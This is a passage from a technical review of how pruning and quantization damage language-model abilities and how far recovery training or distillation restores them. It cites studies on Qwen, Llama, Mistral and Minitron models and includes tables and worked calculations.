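A more direct test is to ask a model the same question in two formats. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, did this with Qwen3-8B before and after zeroing half its weights with Wanda, without recovery training. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDi QA, a set of questions about short passages. In open generation, the model read the passage and the question and wrote a few words by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In multiple-choice scoring, the wrong options were the answers to three other questions in the same language.

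The same pruning lowered open-generation scores by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Wen and colleagues took the questions that the parent model had answered correctly in both multiple choice and open generation, and counted how many the pruned model could now answer only in multiple choice. The share was 12% in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Lucky guesses can't explain this. A model that had lost an answer would pick it from four options a quarter of the time, so it should fail about three questions in both formats for every one it guesses correctly, but the pruned model failed few questions in both.

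The right answers also stayed near the top of the compressed model's token ranking. For questions whose answers it could still recognise but no longer produce, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936. For questions the parent had already failed, the median rank was 17.

Greedy decoding misses an answer in third place, but random sampling sometimes finds it. On 100 questions per language, Wen and colleagues drew ten samples for each question and counted it as reached if any sample was right:

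| | Greedy accuracy | Reached in ten samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 46.9% | 57.0% |
| Pruned | 37.8% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered greedy accuracy by 9.1 points but reach by only 0.7 points. Averaged over five repetitions, sampling recovered 31% of the questions that the pruned model got wrong by greedy decoding, compared with 20% for the parent. The failures that pruning added were therefore easier than usual to reverse. Adding a single worked example to the prompt also reversed many of them, shrinking the gap between parent and pruned model from 23.5 to 5.5 points in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the example may simply have shown the model what kind of answer to write.

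### What the controls rule out

Open generation might suffer more only because it is the harder format. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) points out that the two formats can test the same ability but make different demands on a model. Wen and colleagues therefore ran several checks. When they divided each drop by the accuracy the model could lose in that format, the drop was still about four times as large for open generation as for multiple-choice scoring (0.21 against 0.05). When the model saw the options in the prompt but had to write out its answer, the drop was in between, at 0.10.

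A list of options helped only when it included the right answer. Accuracy was 46.9% with no options in the prompt, 42.2% with three wrong ones, and 75.8% when the right one was added. Choosing wrong options spelled similarly to the right one made little difference. With those options, 26.5% of questions became ones whose answers the model could recognise but not produce, compared with 27.2% with the earlier options. The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct (38.7%), in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini (49.6%) and on XQuAD, a second set of questions about passages (31.9% for Qwen3-8B). Guiding the pruning with text in all nine languages instead of English raised accuracy in both formats but left the gap between them at about 44 points.

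None of these checks deals with the passages. In both datasets the passage normally contains the answer, so the model has to find and copy it. The right word ranking third is less surprising when that word is already in the prompt. The wrong options come from other questions and will mostly be absent from the passage, so a model could often choose correctly by picking the option that appears there. The experiment is good evidence that the pruned model can still locate an answer in a text, but much weaker evidence about whether it can still recall facts from its weights.

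Strict grading may also account for some of the failures. In the paper's example, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The parent replied "Around 1427" and the pruned model replied "the 15th century", which is vague but not false, yet counts as wrong.

### Languages and models where the loss looks real

Sampling recovered 59% of the pruned model's greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. The Bengali result is puzzling because that language also had the highest share of answers that the model could still recognise. Wen and colleagues suspect this is partly due to how the model splits these scripts into tokens. When a word takes many tokens, the model has more chances to go wrong after a good start, so a high rank for the first token is weaker evidence that the model can produce the whole word. In such languages, an answer may pass one test of demotion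 and fail another.

Smaller Qwen models lost the ability to recognise answers as well as to generate them. Wen and colleagues tested versions from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, and multiple-choice accuracy fell clearly less than open-generation accuracy only in the 8-billion and 14-billion versions. In the others, it fell at least as much. A larger model may store the same information in several places, so that pruning weakens it without removing it, though the researchers did not test this. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B but showed a larger gap.

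### Repeated sampling

The same idea can be tried on longer answers. *ShortOPD* removed 4 of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and, before any recovery training, let the model attempt each problem up to 64 times. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct attempt. MATH-500 is a subset of the mathematics test MATH, while HumanEval and MBPP ask for short programs, which the tester runs to check that they work.

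| Test | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | Parent, 1 attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 80.1 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH-500 | 17.7 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval | 2.7 | 8.4 | 20.1 | 75.0 |
| MBPP | 6.6 | 20.2 | 35.0 | 80.5 |

*ShortOPD* concludes that pruning makes whole solutions less likely rather than erasing them. That is a fair reading of the GSM8K row, although the comparison favours the pruned model, which gets 64 attempts to its parent's one. The programming rows support the conclusion much less. If every HumanEval problem had the same 2.7% chance of success per attempt, the pruned model would solve about 83% of them in 64 attempts. It solved only 20.1%, so its successes were concentrated in a small group of problems, and its chance on most of the others was close to zero.

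The calculation uses a simple formula. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then

share solved in k attempts = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows why success over many attempts is weak evidence of ability. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts on average has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64, but a user who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. Even a user who asks 64 times needs some way to tell which answer is right.

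Guessing adds to the problem. One test that Dragoi and colleagues used has only 30 different answers, and an ordinary Qwen model solved every problem in 8,192 attempts. Someone picking from those 30 answers at random would have an 89% chance of being right at least once in 64 attempts. GSM8K answers are also numbers, though from a wider range, while HumanEval requires a working program, which is very hard to produce by chance. This may partly explain why the GSM8K row looks so much better than the HumanEval row.

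Dragoi and colleagues propose counting a problem as solved only if the model solves it in at least a chosen share of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the same Qwen model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. They studied reinforcement learning, not compression, but the measure would suit pruned models equally well.

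A fairer comparison gives the parent as many attempts as the pruned model. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (Song and Zheng, 2026) compares them this way, with up to 2,048 attempts per problem. Two of the models tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, are mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel blocks (experts) and use only a few for each token. With half their experts removed, they kept 92.8% and 75.8%, respectively, of their parents' single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics and programming tests. With many attempts, each solved as many problems as its parent did with the same number of attempts.

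A pruned model can need many more attempts to reach those solutions. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the Qwen parent needed 20 attempts to reach 90% of the coverage it achieved with 2,048. The version with half its experts needed 22. With 80% of the experts removed, the model needed 1,319 attempts and generated about 60 times as many tokens as the parent. Even if pruning did not strictly erase the ability, it is of little use when it takes that many attempts to show.

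Some of this coverage must also be luck. On a second mathematics test, the Qwen model without 80% of its experts solved 235 of 272 problems, against 226 for its parent. It missed 14 that the parent solved, but solved 23 that the parent never did in the same number of attempts. Pruning is unlikely to have taught the model anything, so most of the 23 were probably problems that both models solve very rarely. Song and Zheng add that differences in grading affect this comparison, and that failing to find a solution doesn't prove that none was possible. Repeated sampling can therefore show that an ability survives in some weak form, but not that pruning has erased one.

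Letting a pruned model think longer is not a substitute for giving it more attempts. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that pruned models often find a promising step or even the right answer, then recheck the same cases without making progress, so extra thinking time no longer improves the result. *ShortOPD* reports similar loops. With nine layers removed from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 84% of replies ended in repetition, and GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.1%. Removing more than about 13 layers made the text incoherent.

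### Do errors simply accumulate?

Long answers might fail only because small errors build up. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, give the most detailed version of this explanation. They removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, or eight of the MLP layers that process each token separately, and compared five multiple-choice tests with five that require a written answer:

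| | Parent | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, average | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Written answers, average | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |

A model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. He and colleagues found that removing a layer usually leaves the overall pattern of logits nearly the same but can change the probabilities a lot. For small changes, they derive

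KL divergence ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²),

where Δz is the change in each token's logit, the variance gives more weight to tokens that the parent considers probable, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Adding the same amount to every logit has no effect, so only uneven changes count. Suppose that two tokens have logits of 5.0 and 4.8, which gives them 55% and 45% of the probability they share. If pruning lowers the first logit by 0.3, the shares become about 48% and 52%, and the model's first choice changes.

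A multiple-choice answer depends on a single step. The option letters, such as A to D, were mostly not among the model's most probable tokens, and pruning often left the same letter ahead of the other three. In open generation, each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so one different token affects everything that follows. The parent and pruned models' outputs were much more alike at the first step than at later ones.

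He and colleagues give softmax a role that can't explain failures under greedy decoding, because softmax never changes the ranking of the tokens. In the example, the logits had already switched order before softmax was applied. The accumulation of errors is a more convincing explanation. If it is right, a pruned model should still do well on questions it can answer with a single token.

### Arithmetic and parentheses

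This prediction fails for arithmetic. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Removing some layers did little harm, but removing others sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and on programming tests. Summaries of news articles mostly kept their quality.

Repetition and rambling did not explain these drops. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the text stayed mostly fluent when layers around those most important for mathematics and code were removed. In Mistral-7B, removing layer 24 made the text much more repetitive without lowering the scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

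The researchers noticed that the fluent solutions often contained arithmetic errors. In one, a pruned model correctly worked out that a man had 32 chickens, each laying 6 eggs a day, but then wrote that 32 × 6 = 364. To test arithmetic alone, they asked 200 questions with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checked whether the model gave the highest probability to the right digit. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama greatly reduced accuracy, even though the model had to produce only one token.

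They then compared one-token answers with written ones in Qwen2.5-7B after removing seven of its 28 layers:

| | Right digit ranked first | Right answer when written freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 96% | 80% |
| Pruned | 37% | 22% |

Writing out the answer lowered the parent's score by 16 points and the pruned model's by 15, so nearly all the damage from pruning was already present in the first token rather than caused by errors made while writing.

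The result was similar for parentheses. When Shrestha and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen, programs with unbalanced parentheses became much more common. One pruned model closed a square bracket with a round one. Because these errors occurred within whole programs, the team also wrote 200 short Python expressions missing only the final round, square or curly bracket. The parent model supplied the right one 85% of the time, and the model with seven layers removed did so 40% of the time. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

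These tests rule out accumulated errors as the main cause, but they do not prove that the ability was erased. They count an answer as lost when the model no longer ranks it first, which also happens when the answer is only demoted. Checking its rank or drawing more samples would not settle the question here, because there are only ten possible digits. The right one can't be far from the top, and random guessing would find it within ten attempts 65% of the time. A pruned model that ranks the right digit second may have nearly completed the calculation, or may have ranked it there by chance. Qwen's 37% accuracy was still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so some ability to calculate had survived, but little ability survived on brackets.

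The drop on GSM8K comes more from faulty reasoning than from weak arithmetic. Shrestha and colleagues had a language model classify 100 wrong answers from the parent and 100 from the pruned Qwen after recovery training. Faulty reasoning alone accounted for 67 of the parent's errors and 66 of the recovered model's, while arithmetic slips alone rose from 14 to 23. The researchers interpret this as a shift towards calculation errors. But the parent got about 11% of all questions wrong, and the recovered model about 71%. As a share of all questions, errors from faulty reasoning alone therefore rose from roughly 7% to 47%, and those from arithmetic alone from 1.5% to 16%.

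Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from what each team removed. Wanda removes weights within layers but keeps every layer, so each step of a computation can still happen, if less accurately, whereas removing a layer eliminates a step. Song and Zheng compared kinds of structured pruning on the same models with the same number of attempts. With half their experts removed, the two models solved as many problems as the unpruned originals, but with half their layers removed, they solved only 9.4% and 5.4% as many. Removing half the layers also cuts more computation per token than removing half the experts, so the comparison is uneven. Still, such a large difference after hundreds or thousands of attempts suggests that recovery training has more to rebuild when pruning removes layers.

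## How much ability does retraining bring back?

Two abilities that pruning damages equally can respond very differently to the same recovery training. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, a team at Vishwakarma University in Pune removed layers from four small chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. They chose the layers that least changed the data passing through them, a criterion called Block Influence. They took 2 of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and from OLMo-2-1B, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B. These cuts did serious damage but left enough ability to measure. When the team removed four layers from Llama instead of two, five of the six capabilities they tracked fell as low as the tests could register.

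The recovery data came from six pools of prompts, one for each capability that requires writing and one of general instructions. The parent model wrote the answers, and the team kept only those that passed a check, such as having the correct final answer in mathematics. They then trained LoRA weights in every layer on 1 million or 4.48 million tokens, split equally among the pools. The table shows percentage retention after pruning, after training on 1 million tokens and after training on 4.48 million, for every capability except safety refusal. Function calling means writing a request that another program can execute, and structured output means filling in data in a required format, JSON.

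| | Llama | Qwen | SmolLM2 | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling | 0 → 88 → 90 | 0 → 54 → 62 | 5 → 93 → 77 | 4 → 97 → 98 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 7 → 38 → 58 | 0 → 21 → 29 | 6 → 15 → 34 | 2 → 21 → 37 |
| Structured output | 6 → 149 → 133 | 4 → 73 → 75 | 21 → 90 → 95 | 49 → 77 → 86 |
| Instruction following | 43 → 67 → 70 | 20 → 58 → 59 | 33 → 70 → 77 | 66 → 71 → 73 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 76 → 115 → 115 | 57 → 67 → 67 | 87 → 96 → 94 | 72 → 81 → 80 |

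Pruning almost wiped out function calling and mathematics in all four models. Retraining on a million tokens restored function calling to 54–97% of the parent model's score, but mathematics to only 15–38%. Mathematics problems demand more than the right format, whereas much of the loss in function calling was a loss of format. The pruned Llama produced a machine-readable call only 6% of the time, and the pruned Qwen never did. Once retraining had restored the format, much of the ability to choose the right function and arguments was evidently still there or easy to relearn.

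Llama could retain 149% of its parent's score on structured output because the parent produced valid JSON only 32% of the time, and training on checked examples taught the smaller model to do better. After pruning, Llama's knowledge score was no better than guessing, even though it was 76% of the parent's. Qwen's knowledge scores are more informative because its parent scored 58% on a test where guessing gives 25%. Pruning lowered that to about 33%, and recovery training raised it to only 39%, with no further gain from the longer run. None of the recovery data was aimed at exam knowledge, whereas the mathematics pool came from GSM8K's own training problems. Each score is based on 150 to 300 questions, so differences of less than about ten points may be due to chance.

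Form also came back faster than substance in a study of specialised models. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, took Qwen models built for mathematics or programming and removed up to 35% of the neurons in their MLP layers, starting with those that responded least to the model's speciality compared with ordinary questions and chat. They then trained LoRA weights for two passes over about 7,500 GSM8K problems or 7,000 programming examples. They tested the mathematics models on GSM8K and the programming models on HumanEval, and counted how often a reply failed to stop or fell into repetition. With 35% of the neurons removed, the results in percent were:

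| Model | Parent's accuracy | After pruning | After recovery | Faulty endings, before and after recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, 7B | 94.5 | 57.9 | 73.8 | 99.6 → 18.1 |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 84.0 | 22.4 | 51.3 | 58.5 → 10.5 |
| Programming, 7B | 85.4 | 43.3 | 68.3 | 13.0 → 0.0 |
| Programming, 1.5B | 62.8 | 6.7 | 31.1 | 92.0 → 1.5 |

Retraining removed more than four fifths of the faulty endings that pruning had caused, but regained only 44% to 59% of the lost accuracy. The larger mathematics model had often written a correct answer before it began to loop, which is why it could score 57.9% even though almost every reply had a faulty ending. Each result comes from a single run, and HumanEval has only 164 problems. Siam and colleagues suspect that more varied recovery data would have restored more.

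### Choosing answers and producing them

Models of 7 or 8 billion weights show a similar imbalance. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from four chat models, again choosing them by Block Influence. They then trained the models on about 90,000 prompts from Dolci, a public instruction collection, with answers written by the parent. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits to save memory. The classification figure below is an average over seven multiple-choice tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are stricter versions of the two programming tests, and XSUM asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. All figures are retention in percent.

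| Model | Classification | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | XSUM | Average of the four written tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 39.0 | 75.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 39.8 | 86.1 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 71.5 | 6.6 | 42.1 |

Guessing accounts for part of the gap between multiple-choice and written tests. Guessing would score about 32% on the seven multiple-choice tests, and adjusting for this lowers Llama's retention there from 90% to roughly 83%, still 20 points above its average on written answers. The answers used for recovery training also mattered a great deal. When the team used the answers supplied with Dolci instead of the parent model's own, Llama's retention on written tests was only 32.2%. Milder pruning also helped. With the same recovery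 training, Llama kept 86% after losing two of its 32 layers and 70% after losing six.

The written tests that recover best differ from model to model. Mistral did best on MBPP+ and almost completely lost the ability to summarise, while Qwen and Gemma kept most of their summarising ability and lost most of their programming ability. Generation therefore recovers poorly on average, but that average may be a poor guide to how a particular model will do on a particular task.

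Ability labels can also be misleading. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty, 2025) reports that reasoning survives pruning better than question answering, which seems to contradict the results above. Its reasoning tests are multiple-choice questions on common sense and school science, while its question-answering test, CoQA, requires free-text answers in conversations about short passages. The contrast may therefore be due as much to the test format as to the ability.

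They pruned ten models of 1.3 to 30 billion weights by 10% to 90%, using one method that zeroes single weights, one that merges layers and one that narrows them. For each category of task they fitted the curve

score after pruning = parent's score × P₀ × (1 − r)^α,

where r is the share removed, α sets how fast the score falls and P₀ adjusts the starting level. They repeated the fit after training LoRA weights on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For language modelling, α fell from 0.73 to 0.47, a much gentler decline. For question answering it barely moved, from 2.42 to 2.39, and for the multiple-choice tests it went from 0.22 to 0.24.

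P₀ changed too, so the effect is easier to see at one point on the curve. With half the model removed, the fitted curves give these levels of retention:

| Category | Before recovery training | After recovery training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language modelling | 46% | 62% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 82% | 76% |
| Question answering | 27% | 25% |

The small declines may come from the fitting, but there is no sign of a gain outside language modelling. Even the language-modelling gain partly reflects familiar text, because one of the two tests is perplexity on WikiText-2. The other, LAMBADA, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story passage. The published coefficients combine the two tests, so they don't show how much of the improvement carried over to other kinds of text. Sengupta and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not a theory of recovery.

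### Does more training close the gap?

An engineer with a fixed number of training tokens might try to give more of them to the abilities that need them most. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* compares three ways of dividing 1 million tokens. One gives every pool an equal share, and another gives each pool a share in proportion to the damage. The most elaborate runs 21 short trials on the pruned model and fits a curve for each capability,

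predicted retention = retention after pruning + a × (1 − e^(−x/τ)),

where x is the number of useful tokens, a is the most that training could add and τ sets how quickly the gains arrive. A program then finds the division with the highest total predicted retention, with no pool receiving more than 600,000 tokens.

This planner raised Llama's retention in mathematics from 38% to about 55%, and one version of it raised OLMo's from 21% to 35%. In both cases it gave mathematics about 60% of the tokens. Only the OLMo gain remained after the team accounted for random differences between training runs, and average retention over all six capabilities hardly changed in any model. For Qwen and SmolLM2, mathematics improved little early in the trials, so the planner gave it just 4% to 12% of the tokens, and mathematics retention ended slightly lower than with an equal split. The choice of weights to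 train made a larger difference. Training only the last three layers, instead of LoRA weights in every layer, lowered average retention by 5 to 18 points in three of the four models.

The trials also used 3.48 million tokens. When the team used those tokens for a longer run with equal shares instead, the result matched or beat the planner in every model. The trials had been too short to show how mathematics would recover. SmolLM2's fitted curve levelled off almost at once, with a ceiling of 4%, yet retention reached 34% after 4.48 million tokens. Llama's curve predicted complete recovery by that point, but retention reached only 58%. Early progress is therefore poor evidence of how much of an ability will eventually return.

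Shrestha and colleagues increased the recovery data for Qwen2.5-7B much further, from about 90,000 answers written by the parent model to a million. Retention rose from 32.9% to 53.6% on GSM8K and from 28.3% to 40.8% on HumanEval+. But it fell from 39.8% to 26.1% on MBPP+ and from 86.1% to 71.5% on summaries, so the average rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. They conclude that a shortage of recovery data does not explain the gap. This conclusion is reasonable for written tasks as a group, but retention on mathematics was still improving.

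The team also tried to restore mathematical ability under what should have been the most favourable conditions. The parent model generated eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, and the team trained all the weights of the pruned model on about 54,000 of these solutions in two passes. Before this training, the pruned Llama scored 0.9% on the GSM8K test and the pruned Qwen scored 2.1%.

| Model | Layers removed | Parent's score | Best score after recovery | Training solutions that were right |
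| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 of 32 | 79.3% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 28 | 89.4% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 8 of 32 | 46.1% | 11.3% | 42.6% |

Each score is the highest that model reached on the test questions at any point in training, so it is more likely to be too high than too low. Wrong solutions in the training data may have lowered Mistral's score, but they can't explain most of the shortfall in the other two models.

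The pruned models scored higher, however, with other training. With the same number of layers removed, Llama scored 60.1% on GSM8K after QLoRA training on the broad Dolci prompts, compared with 51.5% after training on GSM8K alone. Mistral reached 28.5% after training on Dolci followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, though with one fewer layer removed, and its score dropped sharply when the reinforcement learning went on too long. Training on narrow data may not repair other skills that word problems require, such as reading the question properly. Even in the best of these runs, Llama scored 19 points below its parent.

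### After billions of tokens

Nvidia's Minitron family includes a 16-layer version of Llama 3.1 8B that was distilled on about 94 billion tokens, more recovery training than any other public model that lost many layers has had. Shrestha and colleagues trained it further on Dolci answers written by its parent. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K and 15.3% on MBPP+, or 49% and 34% of the scores they used for the parent. It also remained poor at single-digit arithmetic.

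This case differs from Shrestha and colleagues' own experiments in the share of layers removed, how they were chosen, the training data and the later stages of training. The public version also predates Nvidia's additional training on mathematics, code, instructions and human preferences, after which Nvidia reports stronger results. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat the case as suggestive. They say none of their experiments shows that recovery after layer pruning is impossible.

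von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*, offer a wider comparison, covering seven compression methods and more than 40 datasets. Only their distilled models had recovery training. The models pruned with Wanda and a similar method, SparseGPT, had none, and neither did the quantized models. Besides the 16-layer Minitron they tested its narrower 32-layer sibling and Low-Rank Clone, which learns to squeeze the parent's weight matrices into smaller ones. The retention figures for mathematics below follow from their raw scores.

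| Compressed model | Recovery training | Knowledge | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, half the weights zeroed | None | 83.7% | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, half the layers removed | 94 billion tokens | 92.3% | 39.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrower layers | 94 billion tokens | 95.1% | 67.2% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, half the weights zeroed | None | 90.4% | 87.5% | 56.3% |
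| Qwen2.5-7B, Low-Rank Clone (43% smaller) | 20 billion tokens | 91.9% | 74.2% | 20.9% |

The two Minitron models have the same parent, about the same size and the same amount of distillation, but the one that kept its layers retained far more of its mathematical ability. Their knowledge scores differ by only three points. In the Qwen rows, a model with half its weights zeroed and no recovery training did better at mathematics than one with 20 billion tokens of recovery training. What pruning removes can evidently matter more than how long the model trains afterwards, although zeroing scattered weights saves less computation.

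Both Minitron models also lost more than half of the parent's score for following instructions and about a third of its combined score on multilingual and social-bias questions. Some of this loss is unrelated to compression, because von Rad and colleagues compare the models with the instruction-tuned Llama, while at least the 16-layer version never had instruction tuning. Test conditions also affect the scores. The same released 16-layer model scored 16.8% on GSM8K in Nvidia's tests and 30.0% in those by von Rad and colleagues. Their overall reasoning score makes recovery look better than the table does, because it includes GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test on which the Minitron models scored 25% and 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

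### Is any of the loss permanent?

*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2023) argues that pruning can remove knowledge that fine-tuning can't restore. Pruning by size removes the weights closest to zero, which engineers often regard as dispensable, much as biologists once regarded DNA that doesn't code for proteins. According to the hypothesis, these small weights hold knowledge that a model needs for difficult tasks.

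To test whether the damage is permanent, they fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa, on single tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They trained it in four ways: with all its weights free to change, with the small weights frozen, with the small weights set permanently to zero, and with the small weights set to zero but allowed to grow back. The version with frozen weights did well, and on the easier tasks it did so even with 90% of its weights frozen. Both versions with zeroed weights did clearly worse. If small weights were useful only as spare capacity, the version that could regrow them should have done well and the frozen version should have done poorly. So the values learned in the original training mattered, and fine-tuning did not rebuild them.

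The experiment doesn't fully support the word "irreversibly" in the paper's subtitle. The pruned models were retrained only on examples of the task at hand, whereas the removed weights had been learned from a huge body of general text. Two of the measures of difficulty that Yin and colleagues use also make the results hard to interpret. One is the amount of fine-tuning data, with fewer examples counting as harder. On that measure, it is hard to tell whether harder tasks suffer more or less training recovers less. Another is the number of options in a multiple-choice question. A model that falls from 60% accuracy to guessing loses 17% of its score when there are two options and 58% when there are four, even if pruning has done the same damage in both cases.

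The experiments from 2026 partly support the hypothesis, but only indirectly, because they removed layers or neurons instead of small weights. Mathematics and programming tend to recover less than multiple-choice knowledge, and Siam and colleagues found that even the neurons least specific to mathematics contributed to mathematical ability. But GSM8K scores keep rising as training continues, which is evidence against the loss being irreversible.

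### Why recovery is uneven

A task's difficulty only weakly explains how well it recovers. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, OLMo's parent solved 62% of the mathematics problems and 54% of the function-calling tasks, so mathematics was if anything easier for it, yet function calling returned almost completely and mathematics did not. Some very easy tasks also recover badly. Shrestha and colleagues tested their recovered Qwen model on single-digit sums and missing brackets, which pruning alone had badly damaged. Retraining raised its accuracy at ranking the right digit first from 37% to 74%, compared with 96% for the parent, and its accuracy on brackets from 40% to 49.5%, compared with 85%.

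Errors that build up over a long answer explain more of the loss. Suppose a problem takes four steps and the model gets each one right as often as it gets those single-digit sums right. The parent would solve 0.96⁴, or 85%, of such problems and the recovered model 0.74⁴, or 30%. The recovered model keeps 77% of its parent's accuracy on one step but only 35% on four, close to the 33% of its parent's GSM8K score that this Qwen model actually kept. The match is partly luck, since most of the model's GSM8K errors involve faulty reasoning and not just arithmetic, but the calculation shows how a moderate loss in each step becomes a severe one in the final score. One poor word seldom ruins a summary, which may be why Qwen and Gemma kept so much of their ability to summarize.

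Still, accumulating errors can only magnify an existing weakness. When the recovered Qwen model wrote out its answers to the same sums, it scored 59% against its parent's 80%, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 22 points when the models had to choose only a single token, so training had not repaired the individual step.

The most likely reason for that is too little training, at least in the smaller experiments. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, a million tokens were split six ways, so the four small models were trained on only about 170,000 tokens of mathematics, and all four improved with more. But more training did not improve Qwen's knowledge score in that study, and in the larger Qwen model it improved some written tasks while others got worse, so the kind of data matters as well as the quantity. Minitron is the strongest evidence that quantity alone may not be enough, but it lost half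 its layers, and its 32-layer counterpart did much better on the same number of tokens. In the experiments that removed fewer layers, mathematics was still improving at the largest general budgets (4.48 million tokens for the small models and a million answers for the larger Qwen), so we can't tell where the gains would have stopped.

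## What should the compressed model be trained to match?

Besides choosing the recovery data, an engineer has to choose between ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the actual next token (the label), and distillation from the parent model. A model trained on labels can match the parent's average loss exactly and still behave quite differently.

### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

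Label training reduces the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(label), where q(label) is the probability that the model gives to the right token. It makes no difference how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Distillation usually reduces the KL divergence from the parent, which at each position is

KL(p‖q) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p is the parent's distribution and q is the student's. This is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

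Suppose that only three tokens are possible and the first is the label:

| | Token 1 (label) | Token 2 | Token 3 | Cross-entropy | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Student B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.416 |

Both measures use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat. All three models have a cross-entropy of −log 0.5, or 0.693, because each gives the label a probability of 0.5. But student B swaps the parent's probabilities for the other two tokens, so its KL divergence is 0.4 × log 4 − 0.1 × log 4 = 0.416. If the models sampled from these probabilities, student B would produce the third token four times as often as the parent.

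The difference between the two losses shrinks when the parent generates the labels. If labels were sampled at random from the parent's distribution, 40% would be token 2 and 10% would be token 3. Over many such labels, the average cross-entropy would be 0.943 for student A and 1.359 for student B, a gap of 0.416. Training on enough of the parent's text therefore moves the student towards the parent's distribution. This may be one reason Shrestha and colleagues recovered more with answers from the parent than with the answers in their dataset. Training on labels from any other source moves the student towards that source instead.

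### Label training and distillation after 4-bit quantization

The same effect appears in real models. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two losses on models converted to NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format.

Both versions simulate the rounding during training. The training program keeps a precise copy of each weight, rounds it for every calculation and applies the corrections to the precise copy. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and the precise copy is 0.34, the model calculates with 0.3. After a few small corrections the copy may reach 0.36, and the model then calculates with 0.4. The rounding function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would normally make every correction zero, so the program ignores the rounding when it calculates the corrections. Engineers call this the straight-through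 estimator. Xin and colleagues reserve the name "quantization-aware training" for the version with labels and call the other "quantization-aware distillation".

They trained a 49-billion-weight reasoning model, Llama Nemotron Super V1, on about 300 million tokens from its own fine-tuning data, then tested it on 5,000 examples held back from training:

| | Cross-entropy on labels | KL divergence from parent |
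| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.408 | 0 |
| Label training | 0.408 | 0.311 |
| Distillation | 0.416 | 0.004 |

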